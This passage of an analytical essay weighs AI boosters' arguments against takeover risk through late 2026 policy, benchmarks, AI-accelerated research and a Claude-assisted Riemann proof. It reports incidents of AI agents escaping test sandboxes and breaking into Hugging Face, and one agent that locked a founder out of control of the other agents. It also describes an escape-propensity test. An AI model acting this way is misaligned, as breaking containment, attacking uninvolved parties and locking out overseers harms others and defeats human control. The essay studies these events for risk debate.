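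Sacks was an adviser rather than a full-time official when CBS interviewed him on 14 September. That week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said. He blamed the election season for giving politicians a reason to amplify the fear. He also said that the risks "can be managed" and that he wanted to proceed safely rather than stop.

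According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks told Amodei, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He thought it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. Taken at face value, this is what many safety advocates have been asking for. Sacks doesn't reach their conclusion because he assumes that someone else can control the technology. He said companies that can't make their products safe should "step aside for people who can do that". If nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers, his advice would require every company to stop.

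Sacks rejects a general halt because of China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS. The argument is strong against a pause with no end date, but it fits less well with the Goldilocks post, in which no lead lasted long. If companies can overtake one another every few months, a six-month pause should set the United States back about six months, and it could catch up afterwards. A short delay would do permanent damage only if an early lead grew by itself, as the theory of rapid take-off predicts. Amodei had in any case asked for a slower pace, not an end to development.

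Trump took the same side on the same day. According to CBS, he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and claimed that the government already regulated the industry enough. Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A week later, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described his doctrine as "accelerationist". The label is fair as a description of policy, but it doesn't imply that Trump shares Verdon's hopes for a civilisation spread across galaxies.

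### An official name for AI

On 29 September, two weeks after he rejected guardrails, Trump signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. That day, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

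These names don't show that the government now expects machines that far exceed the best humans. None of the accord's reported terms depend on anyone building such machines. The terms include auditors and board committees, which one would also ask of a bank or a company that sells today's models. The journalist Robert Wright, talking to Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, called the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That name describes the contents at least as well and doesn't mention superintelligence.

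The simplest explanation for the president's wording is that "super intelligence" has become a grander name for AI. A government that expected AI to outthink its own generals and scientists would presumably want more than an accord in which companies promise to watch themselves. Wright thinks the timing was political, with Trump trying "to avoid getting run over by the doom train" after a summer of alarming incidents and five weeks before an election.

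Sacks also began to talk as though superintelligence were real. On the All-In episode of 7 November, four days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he said it was "100%" certain that they would push hard for AI legislation. He expected them to create a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model, and to use it to suppress "disinformation and misinformation", as he believes the government did through social media companies during the pandemic. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that the end state would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

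He had raised a similar fear in August 2025, when he wrote in the Goldilocks post that a marriage of corporate and state power was the most likely dystopian outcome of AI. He gave the same example of officials who turn "Trust & Safety" departments into censors, and used the fear to explain why it was good that no superintelligence had emerged. By November 2026 he was arguing that superintelligence made the censors so dangerous. The new regime would be "infinitely more powerful", he said, "because we're talking about superintelligence here".

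This fear is about how people would use AI, so it is consistent with the view that AI is a tool. But it also implies that the tool could be very powerful. If superintelligence would make a federal department infinitely more powerful, it would do much the same for a company, or for the system itself if nobody could control it. Sacks argues that several companies will balance one another, but that doesn't address a system nobody can control.

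### Sacks and the "new species"

In another clip, Sacks comes close to expressing a fear of AI takeover. He says his "biggest worry" is that a frontier company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as "a new species". It would believe that it has moral status, and perhaps feelings, and that it is free to reject instructions from humans, "including its creator". He calls this a recipe for Frankenstein and names Anthropic's Claude as the example.

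The clip was circulating on X on 1 December 2026 but may be much older. Some people have treated it as part of Sacks's reaction to Amodei's essay of the day before, though the post gives neither a date nor the name of the show. A summary by Summify describes an All-In discussion of a "Dr. Frankenstein theory" of Anthropic, which holds that the company is trying to "midwife a deity", and Shortform (2026) dates what appears to be the same episode to 29 May. If Sacks made the remark then, he called the alarm about AI a panic some months after naming a disobedient superintelligence as his biggest worry.

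Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, criticised Anthropic for the same reason in September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026). He insists that AI systems are hollow inside and have no motivations of their own, but he thinks a company that trains a model to believe it may be conscious will create a "synthetic species" that people may be unable to control. His evidence is the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, in which the company writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally.

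Sacks's description of that document is only partly accurate. Anthropic does allow Claude to refuse instructions it finds seriously wrong, even Anthropic's own, but it also asks Claude not to resist or undermine people who are legitimately trying to correct it or shut it down. It is not yet clear whether training can reliably produce a model that refuses some orders but still accepts correction, and Sacks could reasonably doubt that it can.

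Sacks's doubt would take him far from the tool view, however. In August 2025 he reassured people that models did not set their own objectives at all. In the clip he fears a model that would reject its maker's objectives. The two statements are compatible, because people would have trained the model he fears to be defiant, intentionally or not. But anyone who accepts that training can produce a defiant superintelligence by mistake has accepted most of what safety researchers say about conflicting aims. The remaining disagreement is about the cause. Sacks blames one company's philosophy, so he can hope that a company with a better philosophy will be safe. Believers in instrumental convergence think that even a model trained only to be an excellent assistant could resist correction.

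### Beliefs or vocabulary?

Sacks's dated statements look less erratic next to what he was arguing against each time.

| Date | What Sacks said about very powerful AI | What he was arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superintelligence beyond our control is a legitimate worry, but people exaggerate it | Anthropic's warnings |
| August 2025 | The story of a rapid take-off was wrong, and people overhype AGI | Forecasts of doom and mass unemployment |
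| September 2026 | The risks are manageable, and the alarm is becoming a panic | Amodei's call to slow down |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence would make state censorship far more powerful | A federal department that approves models |

The policy in the right-hand column is always a restraint on the companies or a warning that might lead to one. Sacks doubts superintelligence when the prospect of it is a reason to regulate, but treats it as formidable when regulators might control it. A charitable reading is that he has steadily believed concentrated power is the main danger from AI, and has gradually raised his estimate of how powerful AI will be. This explains more than the cynical reading, that he believes whatever suits his argument, because he already feared censorship in 2025, when that fear did little for his case against the doomers.

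There is also better evidence than his vocabulary that his beliefs changed. Between the two summers, AI agents became far more capable, and some broke out of their test environments. In August 2025 he said that somebody had to prompt a model heavily and check its work at every turn, which he could hardly have said in the same way a year later. He told CBS that the companies had to make their products safe and should stop if they couldn't, a more serious demand than anything in the Goldilocks post.

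The evidence points the other way for Trump. He adopted the word within weeks of rejecting guardrails and attached it to a nonbinding agreement. Politicians often take up their critics' language when the public is worried, since they give up very little by doing so.

The Trump administration has acted more forcefully than it has talked, though not because of a theory about superintelligence. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everybody. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Access returned about three weeks later, after Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Freedom Bunker, which recounts the episode, reports that Sacks defended the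 administration the next day and said the ball was in Anthropic's court.

The directive was a national security measure aimed at foreign users, and the government could issue it without believing that the models might act on their own. But a government that has analysed and approved one frontier model is in a weak position to call such approval unthinkable. Sacks could reply that a single emergency order is different from a permanent approval queue, and he soon had a chance to do so.

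### A divided White House

By July, according to the same account, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would "vet the safety" of AI models. It would be based on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers, and like FINRA it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Sacks attacked the idea in August. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind it and that calling it self-regulation was a "fig leaf". He said it would become a "DMV for AI", like the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for their tests while China won. He was right that a body that tests models before release and reports to the government is a regulator, whatever it is called. But the wait would depend on how many models needed testing, and a rule that covered only the most capable ones would apply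 to a handful of companies.

Sacks's quarrel with colleagues also seems to have been personal. Wright told Shapira that, according to someone in a position to know, the White House had pushed Sacks out of the czar's job. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had wanted an orderly process for making policy and found him intrusive. The Daily Beast also reported a rift between Sacks and Wiles. Wright's account rests on one unnamed source, and the formal change of role would fit an ordinary departure equally well. Sacks kept his access. He was in the photograph when the companies signed the accord, and Wright says he is still influential.

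The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright guesses that the purpose is to let Republican candidates say they are "all over this thing", and that nothing will come of it. Axios reported that the investigation had been running for weeks before it became public, which makes a pure election stunt somewhat less likely.

The division extends to Congress, where some Republicans support the federal power over frontier models that Sacks attributes to the Democrats. Before the election John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. In the House, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland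 security secretary order companies to throttle or shut down their AI products. Trump could veto either bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

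## Have these boosters' predictions held up?

Sacks and LeCun both based their arguments partly on forecasts, and by December 2026 enough had happened to check four of them. As Sacks expected, no single model has pulled far ahead of its rivals. Language models haven't stalled, although LeCun's doubts about their grasp of the physical world still have some merit. AI has begun to speed up AI research, a possibility boosters tended to dismiss, but this hasn't led to anything like an intelligence explosion. People have mostly kept control of AI, with an alarming exception in July 2026.

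### The lead keeps changing hands

Sacks observed in his 2025 post that the leading companies kept overtaking one another, and they have continued to. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranks models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Different models take different tests, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which puts all the models on one scale. By Epoch's record, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Later in 2026 the top two models came from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

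The top score also rose faster during those years, so the constant overtaking that Sacks pointed to was compatible with accelerating progress. Epoch calculates that the top score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before, an increase of about 90%. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Points on the index have no natural unit, so the 90% figure applies only to this scale.

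The index mostly covers models the public can use. A company whose AI had begun to improve at a runaway pace would probably use it internally first, so outsiders would find out late. Anthropic finished training three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has barely changed, apart from one jump. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable.

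METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to the internal scores. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, compared with 1.4 times for all developers together, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. If that difference is real and lasts, Anthropic will make as much progress in a year as a company at the lower rate makes in about 16 months. METR suggests two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

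Sacks was therefore right about the models people can buy, but nobody outside the companies can yet say with confidence that he was right about the models they haven't released.

### Have language models stalled?

LeCun's forecast is harder to check, because a technology can improve greatly and still never reach human-level intelligence. But his compounding-error argument implied that language models would do especially badly at long tasks, and METR has measured their performance on such tasks for years.

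METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games, all solvable by people, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

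| Test | Earlier best | Later best | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) | METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable, because it had too few long tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch had to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems |
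| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | The score depends heavily on the software around the model |

If a model is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task, as in LeCun's formula, its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt), where λ is its error rate per minute. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69/λ, so a rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would mean that the error rate fell by a factor of about 270 in three years. A model that finishes half of all 16-hour tasks would finish 80% of five-hour tasks, but a company that needs 99% reliability could use it only for tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

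Errors in the problems can't easily explain the FrontierMath result, since GPT-6 Astra took the version that Epoch had corrected in June 2026. The model later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated. One reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

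ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun means by intelligence, and he could have cited the March 2026 scores as strong support. Scores six months later no longer supported him, though the size of the change depends on whether the software around a model counts as part of it. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models.

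A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever passed a check. They also connect it to tools, so that it can run programs, search for information and keep notes. Even if LeCun counts this as the major redesign he asked for, companies made it by building on language models rather than abandoning them.

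Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and recent results reflect this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest measurements, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, said he wasn't surprised.

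Hong tried six models on real office tasks from Epoch's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models can complete are much shorter in real work than on METR's tests. He also finds that the length of task models could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam describes benchmark designers as competent and honest, and attributes the gap between tests and real work to the tests' need for tasks that a machine can mark.

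These results weaken forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, but they don't show that progress has stalled. A system that merely repeated its training data, with better software around it, would hardly have gone from 5% to nearly 100% on research mathematics in 14 months.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Whether he was right determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

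The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Their certification rests on four checks:

1. The statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
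3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one that resembles it.
4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude Code to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on an AI's judgment.

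The result is therefore about as secure as a mathematical result can be, although people don't yet understand it. The Fields medallist James Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay the million dollars it offers for a solution. Mowshowitz reported a few days later that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which makes it more manageable.

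In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. That seems right. Alpöge chose the promising approach, and his guidance was probably essential. But he also says that Claude often "outpaced" him and made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, so he couldn't always follow the work.

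Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters because people had named such a proof in advance as a warning sign. The problem was the obvious choice long before anyone knew whether it would suit AI, whereas a sceptic could say of results earlier in the year that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Yudkowsky also said that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research.

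The proof doesn't contradict what LeCun said in Seoul in October, when he exempted mathematics and software from his claim that AI only replays existing knowledge. But if a machine can help settle the best-known open problem in mathematics, that exemption covers much of what people have always meant by intelligence.

### What remains of LeCun's case

When Elon Musk responded to the proof by welcoming the world to the Singularity, LeCun pointed to AI's limits in the physical world. He wrote that we supposedly have superintelligence but no level-5 autonomous driving, though a typical 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

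A level-5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, but only in places and conditions their operators have chosen, so LeCun is right by that definition. One reader objected that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of training. LeCun would probably agree, since he thinks children spend those years building the model of the world that language models lack.

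LeCun's point is weaker than it was a year ago. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks for which nobody trained it, and it has shown robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, according to the company, the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If so, LeCun's rule that specialised machines always beat general ones has failed in the field where he is most confident. But these are a company's claims about its own product, and a simulated robot doesn't have to cope with wet floors or pets. A robot that could tidy an unfamiliar house as well as an eight-year-old would be much stronger evidence against him.

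### AI has begun to speed up AI research

An intelligence explosion would need AI to do AI research, and AI has started to do some. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic said it used its own models to make these ratings.

Leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps people with the work it doesn't lead. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

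The private version of that report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

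METR's own estimate followed on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and hiring. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmarks suggested a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7, and Anthropic would have sped up by nearly 20% without it.

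Readers have good reason to treat these numbers with care. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

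Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. People are poor judges of this, and the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. But the estimate could be true even though the company is only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole would take about half as long. The other 45% would then take up most of the time, so speeding up the fast part further would hardly help. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

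Doubling the pace of AI research doesn't by itself cause an intelligence explosion, because the research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. In a simple toy model, each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If each improvement is 1.5 times harder to find than the one before and the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. Progress keeps accelerating, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. If each improvement is instead 2.5 times harder to find, the generations take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, so progress slows down despite the repeated doubling in research speed.

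Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, which matches the slower case. METR's assessment, published later, makes the faster case more plausible but doesn't establish it. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, even the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

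Safety advocates have reacted with alarm. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it extends one year of data from one company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

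The best available evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up its own development, which some boosters deny. Boosters who say only that no runaway has begun are still right. People remain in charge of the research at Anthropic, and AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Alexandr Wang's warning

Two days after Alpöge released his proof, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". The post attracted a lot of attention because Meta, LeCun's former employer, has been one of the companies least willing to slow down.

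Wang argued that models now have enough intelligence but lack specialist know-how, practical connections to other systems and experimental results, all of which people can supply. He said that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He therefore expects AI to automate its own research, and he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

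The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is the weak step in Wang's argument. A proof is very hard to find but easy for a machine to check, while a research direction that is easy to think of may take a year to test. The models that METR tested couldn't design one useful evaluation, which is surely less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. With his remark about teenage drivers, LeCun also argued that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. But much of AI research consists of writing code and improving a number that a computer can measure, so Wang's conclusion requires only part of his claim to be true.

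Wang doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants every company to spend most of its computing power on customers rather than on self-improvement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Fithian called the post a "milquetoast call" to proceed thoughtfully, according to Common Dreams.

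### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

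METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

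LeCun thinks the agents did what people had asked of them, and that OpenAI had badly built its sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments for running software that might do damage. Much of this is right. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and a better sandbox would have kept the hacking inside the test. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents hated anyone or hoped to rule the world.

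Safety advocates reply that unintended conduct under weak containment is the risk they have been describing. OpenAI asked its agents to hack a test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. If the agents still "did as asked", that is little comfort, because people had asked for something other than what they wanted. Russell's hypothetical robot, which resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee, also does as asked. The agents broke into another company to learn how the scoring worked, as a step towards their goal, and under the theory of instrumental convergence, trouble begins with such steps.

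Both readings may be true, because LeCun explains why OpenAI failed to contain the agents, while safety advocates explain why it needed to. Neither explanation settles whether AI could take over. The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers and cause harm that nobody intended, but not that they could keep power against organised resistance, as a takeover would require. The agents at Hugging Face never had to do this, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what they were.

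It isn't good evidence of human control either, because the attack had been over for a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. More capable agents with a reason to hide might have gone unidentified for longer. But defenders will also have better AI, and they now know what to look for.

Smaller failures can have ordinary causes. In late November a start-up co-founder, Sy Campos, wrote that an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the company's group of AI agents, frozen the lead agent and locked another co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. In Campos's explanation, which Mowshowitz reprints, the trouble began when a security question set off a content filter and stopped the lead agent from working. LeCun could call that bad engineering too, but an engineer would still want to know why the replacement agent locked out a person.

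Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations better than accidents can. Anthropic has released a test called Siren, which puts agents in 26 sandboxes with incentives to leave and records whether they try to escape and what makes them more likely to. If agents rarely try when nothing in their task rewards it, LeCun's diagnosis will be more plausible. If they often try anyway, stronger sandboxes will still help, but companies will be relying on them to contain systems that are trying to escape.

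## Which premises does each booster reject, and which does each keep?

Boosters who dismiss AI takeover agree about little else. Their estimates of when machines will outdo us range from a year or so to decades. Nobody in the table below rejects all seven premises or flatly denies the first, that machines can surpass humans at nearly all cognitive work.

### The premise table

Each row covers what the person said or wrote on the dates shown. "Mixed" means the person accepts only part of the premise or has made statements that are hard to reconcile. A dash means the person's statements on those dates don't settle the question. David Sacks has two rows because he talked about superintelligence so differently in 2025 and 2026. The last three people, Guillaume Verdon (the founder of e/acc), Prakash Narayanan (a pro-AI commentator) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, are included for contrast.

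| | 1. Can surpass us | 2. Near | 3. Language models lead there | 4. Sudden acceleration | 5. Conflicting aims | 6. Could take power | 7. Posthuman or cosmic stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun (2019–2026) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Mixed | Rejects | – |
| David Sacks (May and August 2025) | Mixed | Rejects | – | Rejects | Mixed | Mixed | – |
| David Sacks (September and November 2026) | Accepts | Mixed | – | – | – | Mixed | – |
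| Marc Andreessen (2023, May 2026) | Mixed | Mixed | – | Mixed | Rejects | Rejects | Mixed |
| Andrew Ng (2015, 2023) | Accepts | Rejects | – | – | Rejects | Rejects | – |
| Jensen Huang (January and March 2026) | Accepts | Mixed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Guillaume Verdon (2022–2023) | Accepts | – | – | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Accepts |
| Prakash Narayanan (autumn 2026) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Mixed | – | Rejects | Mixed |
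| Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023–2025) | Accepts | Mixed | Mixed | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

LeCun is marked "mixed" on conflicting aims because he agreed with Stuart Russell in 2019 that people will sometimes give machines bad objectives, but he expects people to fix the problem. In an undated clip, Sacks fears a disobedient "new species." If the clip came from that autumn, the entry for conflicting aims in his second row would be "accepts."

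Yudkowsky is less certain than his reputation suggests. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they don't claim to know when it will arrive or whether language models will lead to it. They want a ban now because it might arrive soon.

### Ng and Huang

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and the education company Coursera, joked at an Nvidia conference in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison leaves open the possibility that the problem may be real one day, just as Mars may one day be crowded. In a talk at Stanford in 2023, Ng guessed that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was still decades away, perhaps 30 to 50 years.

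In December 2023, Ng described in his newsletter, The Batch, how he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave the model a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that people cause most of them. GPT-4 never called the function under any wording he tried, and instead selected options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that an AI was extremely unlikely to wipe us out by accident while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal.

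The experiment is good evidence against the crudest version of the paperclip story, in which a machine follows an instruction literally without knowing that people would object. But Ng offered the model an action that anyone would recognise as monstrous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so through many smaller steps, none as obviously wrong as starting a nuclear war. GPT-4 could also do only tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes.

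Ng wants AI to go faster, and has argued that this would help humanity survive. When AI researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, he replied that the threats he could think of were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would help with all of them. This argument works only if AI is less dangerous than the problems it solves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in a million from asteroids. If AI removed all three risks, that would justify accepting a risk from AI of up to about 1 in 900. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics much higher, at 1 in 30, but AI could make those either less or more likely. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, whereas Ng thinks it is tiny, so Ng can accept Ord's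 other figures and still want to speed up.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "god AI", which would understand language, genomes, molecules and physics supremely well. He supposed it might exist someday, but on a biblical or galactic timescale. Two months later he told Lex Fridman that he thought we had already achieved AGI, which Fridman had defined as AI that could start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang added that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero.

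Huang can hold both positions because Fridman's definition sets a low bar and "god AI" a very high one. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns systems between the two, such as one that does AI research better than the best people at Nvidia or OpenAI. Huang doesn't say in either remark when he expects such a system.

### Andreessen's manifesto

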